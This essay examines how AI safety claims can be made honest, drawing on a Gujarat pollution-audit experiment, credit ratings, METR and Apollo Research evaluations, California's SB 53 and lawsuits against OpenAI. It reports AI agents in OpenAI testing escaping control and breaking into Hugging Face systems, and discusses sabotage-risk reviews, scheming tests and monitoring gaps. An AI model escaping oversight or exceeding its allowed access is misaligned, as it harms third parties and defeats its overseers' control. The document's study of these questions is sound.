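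- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

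Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of factories under the old arrangement, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported only 7% of readings for suspended particles, an air pollutant, as above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors had also placed 73% of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the colleges found only 19%. A reading in that range passes without looking unusual. Some very clean factories apparently also received such readings, because inventing a number was cheaper than measuring, so not every false reading favoured the client.

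Across all pollutants, auditors under the old arrangement falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some false reporting continued under the new arrangement, where auditors put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so better auditors can't explain the difference. These auditors stayed impartial much more often once the client no longer chose and paid them, though some psychologists had argued that impartiality is impossible for auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests.

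Factories under the new arrangement also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for large violations. Factories had good reason to take it seriously, since it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them in the year before the study.

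The researchers introduced the changes together, so they couldn't tell how much each one contributed. They think the parts depend on one another, because re-checks do little if factories can still choose auditors known for leniency, and random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the results. The researchers estimated that taking the readings properly raised an auditor's costs by about 26,000 rupees, while the average fee rose by only 21,000, so an auditor who started doing the work usually made slightly less money per audit than before.

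### When the issuer pays for the rating

A safety claim about a rare disaster is more like a credit rating, which grades how likely a borrower is to repay, than a pollution reading, which can be wrong on the day an auditor takes it. Investors rely on credit ratings, but the company or bank that issues the debt usually chooses and pays the rating agency.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how ratings are affected when the rated company pays the agency. One of them, Strobl and Xia (2011), compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, gave to the same companies. Their ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

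Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans that banks divide up and sell to investors. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that issued them, which was closer to the business side. The gap in accuracy also predicted later downgrades. People in the agency therefore had a better estimate than the one investors saw, which is close to understatement as defined for safety claims. An AI company would have the same problem if its safety researchers were more worried than its published report indicated.

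In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge for their ratings up front. Without such a rule, an issuer can collect preliminary opinions from several agencies and pay only the agency whose opinion it likes best. The agreement made an agency's fee depend less on its rating, but the issuer could still take its next bond elsewhere. Later US laws restricted the other services agencies could sell and made them easier to sue, but issuers still chose and paid them. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors in any industry.

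### Who pays AI evaluators

The two best-known private evaluators of advanced AI have opposite policies on fees. METR is funded by donations, mostly from foundations and wealthy individuals, and earns a little from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept large amounts of free tokens for using the companies' models, and it promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict of interest it can't remove.

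Free use of models is worth money, but it mainly makes METR more dependent on access. If a developer withdrew free use, METR would have to pay for its tests or run fewer of them. Donors to an organisation that studies how humanity might lose control of AI may also find alarming results more interesting than dull ones. But METR has agreed several times that the risk from Anthropic's current models was low, which suggests that donations aren't pushing it towards alarming conclusions.

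Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against the people they work for, charges its clients. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that evaluators should earn a fair market price, as they do in more established industries. Apollo refuses work where payment depends on the result, and it takes no side grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a developer take no part in evaluating it.

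These rules would have passed Cuomo's test, but they still let the client choose a different evaluator next time. They may also matter more now, because Apollo announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, which has a stated social purpose but can also have shareholders.

Taxpayers fund government institutes, so they don't need a developer's fee. They still depend on the developer for access unless a law requires it, and their ministers may want AI companies to invest in the country. The UK's AI Security Institute also supports METR. Public money that reaches an evaluator without passing through the developer is AI's closest equivalent to Gujarat's central pool.

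| What changed in Gujarat | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Researchers assigned auditors at random | None: developers choose their evaluators |
| A central pool paid a flat fee | Donors pay METR; clients pay Apollo Research a fee that doesn't depend on the result |
| Colleges re-measured a fifth of the readings | Others can repeat some tests, but nobody can re-measure a rating of "low" |
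| Accurate auditors earned more | None |

The re-checks are the hardest part to copy for AI. A second team can measure the concentration of particles in boiler smoke ten days later, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks the science does not yet support talk of "auditing". Auditors need claims they can verify or falsify, and AI companies seldom make them.

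Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme that might help, in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes what the inspector ought to find and then checks whether he reports it. For AI, a regulator could give evaluators models deliberately trained to have hidden faults. An evaluator that found nine out of ten planted faults would have earned some trust without anyone waiting for a disaster. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the score would be an upper limit on how much to trust the evaluator.

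### What METR has said about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what a dependent evaluator will publish. The series began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, so the reviewers could see what the public would not see. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and explained how its two reviews differed, which makes it harder for a company to fix a document quietly after a reviewer has read it.

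METR took no fee for its October 2026 review, but Anthropic decided what the reviewers could read and had the right to block publication. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

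METR replaced Anthropic's case with a different one, but both published the same rating, so a reader who saw only the headlines would wrongly think that METR had confirmed the company's case. A risk that is low because a company has trained its models to behave well might stay low as they improve, but one that is low because the models aren't yet capable enough will rise, and Anthropic's models were improving quickly.

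Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk, which limits what anyone can learn from the rating. Suppose the methods give a rating of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A "low" rating is then only about 1.6 times as likely when the risk is low as when it is high. After seeing some examples that Anthropic left out of its public report, the reviewers also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report couldn't have learned this if METR hadn't seen the internal one.

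Anthropic let METR publish all of this about a month before Anthropic's shares began trading. Anthropic asked for changes, and METR made minor ones to the wording and method but changed none of its conclusions. This is good evidence that METR will criticise a company it depends on for access, and that Anthropic will sometimes allow it. It is weaker evidence about what METR left out, because a reviewer who knows the company holds a veto may avoid writing anything the company would want to redact. In the same month, METR also published a review that found gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents.

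A company's choice of what an evaluator reviews also matters. METR reviewed two parts of the August report, on misalignment and on automated research. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) argues that the most serious admission was in another part, on chemical and biological weapons, which disclosed that an eleven-month gap in a classifier had left conversations with contractors unscreened. Most news coverage led on the misalignment rating. METR specialises in the subjects it reviewed, so the scope of its review makes sense, but a favourable review of one section can make a whole document look sounder than it is.

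### More access, less evidence

In mid-October 2026 Anthropic began letting six METR employees work in its offices with access similar to that of its own staff. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) says Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive details. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

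The end of the veto is a gain for METR, but deeper access has made its evidence harder for others to check. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR's pilot assessment of four companies, noted that the companies had redacted almost nothing important to its conclusions. By November, Anthropic was removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up research. According to METR, the company said it was protecting confidential details that could help rival developers move faster.

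That reason is plausible, but a developer might also give it to hide something embarrassing. As a partial remedy, METR had negotiated the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but have to trust METR's interpretation of it. Much of the hidden evidence was open to several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have disagreed with METR's. Six weeks earlier, Cotra had warned that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on judgments that outsiders can't examine.

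SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the arrangement is a poor substitute for regulation. One objection is that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR had already disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. SE Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw. Another objection is that there are only six evaluators among about 5,300 employees, a ratio of nearly one to 900.

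The strongest objection is that the evaluator lacks power over the company. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and can withdraw it. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. In Gujarat, factories cut their pollution because a regulator that could close them was going to read the audits. If Anthropic disagrees with METR, METR can only make the disagreement public.

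Some campaigners in the AI safety movement argue that evaluators do harm. In their view, a company whose product might kill everyone should have to prove that it is safe, but evaluations let the company carry on until somebody else proves that it is dangerous. They add that evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill end up helping with its public relations. Others reply that legislators are more willing to require audits when competent auditors already exist. Evaluators' work may both make a future law easier to pass and, until then, make companies look better supervised than they are.

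### Assurance levels and licensed verifiers

Some proposals would make these private arrangements more like financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues suggest that every audit of an AI company should state which of four assurance levels it reached. At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do an audit at level 3 or 4.

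This kind of label would have helped readers of METR's October review, who could easily have missed the note that the review was based on a single document. The paper also proposes that audit findings lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true. METR's agreement that risk was low because the models had limited abilities would then expire when a more capable model arrived.

Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors' independence by requiring them to disclose their financial relationships and by standardising the terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. They would also require people to wait before moving between audit jobs and AI companies, in either direction. A new body, modelled on the one that has overseen US company auditors since 2002, could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They don't propose a specific alternative for how auditors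 are paid, but say that alternatives should be explored urgently.

The waiting period addresses a problem that rules on fees can't, which is that an evaluator may want a job at the company later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, urges the state to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. According to its list of contributors, one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves show how few people have the necessary expertise, though not that either person slanted the report. A long waiting period would shrink the supply of evaluators further.

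Several US states and members of Congress prefer licensed private bodies. Under these schemes, the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses "independent verification organisations" that compete to certify developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes their progress. In spring 2026, Connecticut passed a law creating a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five such bodies. Their certificate would help a developer in court but would not shield it completely. A California bill that would have shielded developers from some lawsuits failed. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

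Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than developers do, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date. They expect private verifiers to be closer to the technology, and competition to push them to keep their standards current. The essay's objection is that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, so competition could just as easily push standards down. In the earlier example, five honest verifiers each have a 70% chance of spotting a serious flaw. A developer that can try them in turn until one passes it has an 83% chance of getting a certificate despite the flaw. A state could reduce the advantage of trying several verifiers by publishing every application and its result.

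AI Frontiers instead proposes making developers buy liability insurance. The developer would still choose the insurer and pay the premium, but an insurer that won customers by being lenient would later have to pay their victims. If the law made cover compulsory, the insurer could also demand to see confidential documents before selling a policy, and the developer couldn't simply refuse. This should work best for harms that are common enough for insurers to learn from and small enough for them to pay for, since an insurer can also have too little money to cover the damages.

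The Gujarat experiment suggests a simpler change to the licensing schemes, in which the state would collect the fees and assign verifiers at random. The cost would be small for the largest developers. At the revenue rate Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026, a 0.1% levy on revenue would raise about $33 million a year from that company alone, enough to employ 60 evaluators at $500,000 each. A second team could then repeat a random sample of the first team's tests.

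Developers would object to showing their secrets to a team they hadn't chosen, particularly one whose staff had friends at a rival or hoped to work there. The state could let each developer strike one of five names from the list before the draw, as lawyers can strike jurors. That would let a developer keep out a team with ties to a competitor, but a developer without that worry would probably strike the strictest team.

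## Who can be sued or fined for a false safety claim?

An evaluator who finds that a company's safety claim is false can publish the finding but can't make the company pay. A court can, if someone shows that the claim broke a law. Most law that applies to AI companies concerns harm. If a chatbot helps someone commit a crime, the victim can sue the developer for negligence or for selling a defective product, whatever the developer said about safety.

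A company can be liable for a false safety claim even if nobody has been harmed. Suppose a company tells the public that it screens every conversation for signs of weapons work when its filter has been off for months. In the US, the company may have broken a new state law on advanced AI, an older law against deceiving consumers, or a law that protects investors.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026 and covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the full text. Frontier developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous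 year also may not make such statements about whether they are following their own safety policies.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers therefore falls outside the ban. As written, the ban covers exaggerating a catastrophic risk as well as playing it down.

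The ban doesn't apply to a developer's statement if it was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". A company that rates a risk as "low" after a competent assessment, and believes the rating, is protected even if a disaster follows. A company that believes the rating but never looked at its own test results isn't protected, because its belief was unreasonable. The exception also doesn't cover a company that publishes "low" while its leaders privately think the risk is high. A case may therefore depend on what people inside the company knew.

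The act separately requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Each developer decides what to promise. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so it doesn't protect a large developer that breaks its framework.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, and only large developers have to pay one. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the act but faces no fine under it. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each. Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue about every 16 minutes, at the rate it reported for the first half of 2026.

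An earlier version of the bill was tougher. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from two weeks before the bill became law. They also added the good-faith exception, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. Anthropic supported the bill, and several technology industry groups opposed it.

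Losing the audits may matter more than losing the larger fine. An auditor could have found out whether a company's statements were true, while even a $10 million fine is less than three hours of Anthropic's revenue. Without audits, the attorney general depends on documents and on people who come forward. The act does require a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the full version for five years. It also bars a developer from punishing employees who work on serious safety risks for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers that it has broken the act.

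### What New York and Connecticut add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), which three partners at the law firm Cooley wrote to advise companies, describes how it works. Like California, New York will require developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model.

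Developers will also have to send New York confidential summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months, and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Both states require a report within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Pao and colleagues, New York's ban on materially false or misleading statements applies to these reports to the state, while California's covers a developer's statements to anyone. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

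A ban on lying to regulators protects the public only indirectly, because the reports are confidential. But a regulator that has a company's frank private assessment can compare it with what the company has published, which outsiders can rarely do.

The Connecticut law that created the state's pilot scheme for private verifiers also requires large developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly report summarising all the anonymous warnings about catastrophic risk that employees have made internally. These reports make it easier to prove that an executive knew a safety claim was false, although the requirement doesn't ban any statement. Suppose 12 employees warn that a model can get around its monitoring, and the next quarterly report includes their warnings. If the chief executive tells investors a month later that the monitoring is reliable, he can't easily claim that nobody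 told him about the problem.

Pao and colleagues expect investors to use the reports this way if a catastrophe makes a company's shares fall. California already has a similar rule in SB 53, which requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for such warnings and to share them with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Developers don't have to share a warning with an officer or director it accuses.

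### The Midas Project's claim about missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year by failing to follow its published framework. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published this Frontier Governance Framework in May. It commits the company to assessing every new model on four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control) and giving it a tier from one to three on each.

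OpenAI then published safety documents for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of them mentioned the tiers.

OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. Under the older policy, OpenAI had given Astra its highest rating for cyber risk, "critical", so it had not presented the model as harmless. The Midas Project pointed out that the older policy has no category for loss of control.

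The dispute depends largely on whether the May document was a promise or a description. Forlini's account of its wording supports the Midas Project's case, because a company that says it will assign a tier has promised something specific. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when it releases a model.

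This kind of case is much easier to prove than one about a false risk estimate, because anyone can read the framework and then look for the tiers. The attorney general wouldn't have to show that any model was dangerous or that anyone at OpenAI meant to mislead. The act doesn't define a single violation, so the maximum penalty would be $3 million if the state treated each release as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each missing tier separately. Only the attorney general can ask a court to decide.

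### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over a different matter. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

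The unfair-competition claim is partly about what OpenAI said. Bonta alleges that the company assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had missed or ignored signs that its agents had got out. He alleges that OpenAI learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it, days later. He also says that the company broke its internal policies and has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these allegations.

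OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. A spokesperson added that the company had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The reply doesn't address whether the earlier assurances were true, though companies seldom argue this in a press statement.

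To win on the assurances, Bonta has to show that they were likely to deceive the public. Under California's unfair-competition law, he doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that any particular person believed the assurances. The penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, far less than SB 53's $1 million, but courts can count a great many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation, for false and misleading claims about the safety of its pelvic mesh implants.

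OpenAI's best defence may be that some of its assurances were too vague to be false, so much will depend on its exact words. Bonta's complaint mentions promises of "appropriate safeguards" and "robust" monitoring, and people can disagree about what those words require. An assurance of constant oversight is easier to check, because it depends on whether somebody was watching the tests.

In the nuisance claim, Bonta argues that the testing itself endangers the public, so a judge who accepted this could order OpenAI to change its methods even if everything it said was true. He also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he objects to. Bonta's office had announced its investigation only two months earlier (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). No ruling had been reported by early December.

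Bonta sued two OpenAI organisations and 100 unnamed defendants. Californian plaintiffs commonly include unnamed defendants so that they can add others later. He did not name any executive.

### Florida's suit against Sam Altman

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI organisations and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten legal claims. Most are about harm, such as those for negligence and defective design, and two are mainly about false statements.

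One of these alleges deceptive practices by all the defendants, including Altman. Uthmeier says they falsely assured the public that ChatGPT was safe and had gone through adequate safety testing. Under Florida law, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. The penalty is up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation counts as wilful if the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was deceptive, so an executive who was careless can face the same maximum penalty as one who lied.

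The other claim, fraudulent misrepresentation, is against OpenAI alone. It concerns the company's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Uthmeier alleges that consumers relied on such assurances in deciding to use the product, and that OpenAI knew or should have known the assurances were false.

Uthmeier alleges that Altman personally took part in the deception, or directed or approved it, and profited from it. According to the complaint, Altman chose which features went into ChatGPT and pushed out GPT-4o without sufficient safety review. If a court accepts this theory, Uthmeier may not have to prove that Altman wrote the misleading statements himself. Of all the cases so far, this one comes closest to Taleb's idea of skin in the game, because Altman would bear a fine himself unless the company or an insurer reimbursed him, whereas a fine on OpenAI falls on everyone who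 owns part of it.

The complaint also uses the defendants' warnings against them. In arguing that ChatGPT's design is defective, Uthmeier says that Altman and the others knew it could do harm, including, "according to them", causing the extinction of humanity. This argument is about harm, but the same warnings could help show that someone who later called the product safe knew otherwise.

OpenAI did not immediately comment when Florida sued, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company hid ChatGPT risks* (2026). In September a spokesperson said that the public wants AI to be developed safely, and that this "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". The company also said it was committed to working with Florida on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

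The only reported ruling so far is about which court should hear the case, and it does not address whether OpenAI or Altman deceived anyone. By July the case was before a federal judge, Aileen Cannon, and Uthmeier was asking to return it to state court (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). In September the federal court agreed that it had no jurisdiction (Mealey's, 2026, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*).

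On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) quotes him as saying in a video, "Stop calling it safe." His motion cited reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of incidents involving their models, most of them not known to have caused real harm. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the case as under deliberation, and no decision on the injunction had been reported by early December.

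### When investors are the ones misled

Consumers who believed a false safety claim may find it hard to measure their losses, but investors can point to the share price. Two federal laws from the 1930s let investors sue. One covers false statements in the documents a company files to sell shares to the public, and the other covers fraud more generally.

| | False statement in the offering documents | Fraud on investors |
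|---|---|---|
| Who can be liable | The company, its directors, the executives who signed, the banks that sold the shares, and experts who agreed to be named | Whoever made the statement, usually the company and its senior executives |
| What investors have to prove | That an important statement was false or misleading | The same, and also that the speaker lied or was reckless, that investors relied on it, and that it caused their loss |
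| Main defence | For the company, that something else made the price fall; for the others, that they checked with reasonable care | That the speaker believed the statement and had not been reckless |
| What it can cost | Up to the fall in value from the offering price | The amount by which the false statement had inflated the price |

If a safety claim in Anthropic's offering documents turned out to be false and the share price had fallen from $83 to $60 by the time investors sued, the full loss on the 980 million shares the company sold would be about $22.5 billion. That is more than 22,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. Investors would rarely recover that much. Damages would exclude any part of the fall that Anthropic proved had other causes, buyers would have to show that their shares came from the offering, and most such cases settle for a small fraction of the loss.

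Neither law makes a company pay merely because its risk estimate was wrong. A rating of "low" is an opinion. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare* (2015), investors can sue over an opinion in offering documents if the speaker didn't really hold it, or if the company left out facts about how it reached the opinion and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never asked a lawyer. A company that called a risk low without testing for it, or after its own safety staff had disagreed, might be in a similar position, although a single dissenting view would not be enough.

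Courts dismiss many lawsuits over safety claims because they consider the claims puffery, which is praise too vague to treat as factual. A case about driverless cars shows how courts can separate puffery from factual claims. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Investors sued both companies and several executives that December, alleging that they had misled the market about the technology and the accident.

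Cruise's executives had repeatedly described its cars as "fully driverless" and as having "Level 4" autonomy. Pao and colleagues recount that in March 2025 a federal court in Michigan let investors go ahead with their claims over "Level 4" but not over "fully driverless", rejecting Cruise's argument that the two phrases meant the same thing. The court found that reasonable investors would have understood "fully driverless" to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car, which was true. But "Level 4" is a term from an engineering standard, under which the car must handle all the driving in certain conditions without a person ready to take over, so the court had a definition to compare with the facts.

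The court also allowed claims about the accident. Cruise had publicly suggested that the car stopped on impact, and the full story came out only after California's motor vehicle department had suspended the company's permit. The court found that the regulators' record differed enough from Cruise's public statements to support allegations that the statements were false and that Cruise knew this or was reckless about it. The court was deciding only whether the suit could continue, so the investors had not yet proved any of this.

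AI safety has few terms as settled as "Level 4". "Safe", "aligned" and "low risk" have no agreed definitions, and a court would probably treat Anthropic's phrase "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" as puffery. But AI companies are now writing definitions for their own terms, such as OpenAI's "critical" cyber rating. If an executive told investors that a model was below that level when the company's own assessment had rated it critical, the investors would have a specific false statement to sue over. The incident reports that California and New York require could serve the same purpose as the regulators' record in the Cruise case.

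Investors are already suing over claims about AI, though most of these suits are not about catastrophe. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up from seven in 2023.

### Who escapes

Individual researchers face little risk under any of these laws. SB 53's fines apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A researcher who drafts part of a risk report usually isn't liable for investor fraud either, because the Supreme Court held in 2011 that a statement's "maker" is whoever has ultimate authority over it. The main exception is someone who knowingly spreads a falsehood to defraud investors. Uthmeier's theory about Altman could in principle apply to a senior researcher who approved misleading claims to consumers, but prosecutors have more to gain by pursuing the company and its chief executive. An academic who says that AI is harmless,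 or that it will kill everyone, usually isn't selling anything, and the US Constitution strongly protects opinions on public questions.

Most evaluators also face little risk of being sued or fined. SB 53's ban applies to developers, so an evaluator that wrongly called a model safe would not break it. A client could sue an evaluator for careless work, but has little reason to if the report was too favorable. Others who relied on the report might want to sue, but courts have long been wary of such claims. In 1931 New York's highest court held that an accounting firm was not liable for mere carelessness to a lender who had relied on its audit, though it could be liable for fraud. Some other states have since allowed more claims by people who relied on an audit. An evaluator would take on a much larger risk if it agreed to be named as an expert in a company's offering documents.

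Companies that have never sold shares to the public avoid liability for public offering documents. They also have fewer investors, who can often ask questions before they buy. But these companies can still commit fraud. Elizabeth Holmes ran Theranos, a private company that made false claims about its blood tests. In 2022 a jury convicted her on four counts of defrauding investors but acquitted her on four counts concerning patients, who could have been hurt by wrong test results. A judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison.

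A private AI developer could be even harder to sue or fine. Suppose it has raised billions of dollars from a few wealthy backers who know the risks, and is training a frontier model but has not yet sold anything. It has no customers to deceive and no public shareholders. California's SB 53 would ban it from making false claims about catastrophic risk, but the act provides no penalty for a developer with so little revenue.

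## Does the threat of liability make safety claims truer, or only more guarded?

A company that might have to pay for a false safety claim can protect itself by checking the claim more carefully, which makes it more accurate. But it can also add warnings, make the claim vaguer, drop it, or avoid learning anything that would show it to be false, and none of these makes the claim more accurate.

### Which response is cheapest?

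Suppose a developer wants to tell customers that it screens every conversation for signs of weapons work. There is a 10% chance that this claim is false. If it is, there is a 50% chance that someone finds out, which would cost the developer $100 million. Publishing the claim unchecked therefore costs $5 million on average. A $2 million review would cut the chance of error to 1% and the total expected cost to $2.5 million, so the review is worth paying for.

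But the developer could also say that it "takes screening seriously", which a court is unlikely to call false. It would then lose only the customers who wanted a firmer promise. Being vague is cheaper than checking if their business is worth $1 million, but not if it is worth $4 million. A developer therefore benefits most from being vague when customers don't ask for details and no law requires them.

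A developer loses little by adding warnings when penalties apply only to understating a risk and customers ignore warnings because every competitor prints similar ones. It can then keep its safety claim and add that filters sometimes fail.

People have the most to gain from ignorance when the law punishes only those who knew the truth. US courts can triple the damages against a company that deliberately infringes a patent, and some technology companies have told their engineers not to read other firms' patents. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would have a reason not to search old transcripts for break-ins by its models. California's SB 53 reduces this incentive because it protects only statements that were both sincere and reasonable, but a court would still have to decide how hard the developer should have looked.

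*Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (2019) examines why companies selling shares keep using stock phrases that can lose them money and attract lawsuits. The best explanation for its findings is that these phrases let a company hide sensitive information or skip some of the work of investigating itself.

### What rating agencies did when lawsuits became easier

In July 2010, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which suddenly increased the liability of credit rating agencies. The agencies had usually defeated lawsuits by arguing that ratings were constitutionally protected opinions. The act let investors sue an agency that had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate a bond properly, and made it easier for the US securities regulator, the SEC, to punish agencies.

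In practice, the new penalties punished only ratings that were too high. An agency that rates a company highly just before it defaults can expect lawsuits, but hardly anyone sues over a poor rating for a company that stays solvent. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) tested whether the agencies responded by investigating more carefully or just by giving lower ratings. It compared 18,606 rating announcements from the four and a half years before the act with 8,019 from the 22 months after it.

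| Measure | Change after the act |
|---|---|
| Odds that a bond has a "junk" rating, meaning below investment grade | 1.19 times as high |
| Odds of a false warning, meaning a junk rating with no default within a year | 1.84 times as high |
| Average fall in a bond's price after a downgrade | From 1.02% to 0.65% |
| Average fall in a company's share price after a downgrade | From 2.46% to 1.25% |

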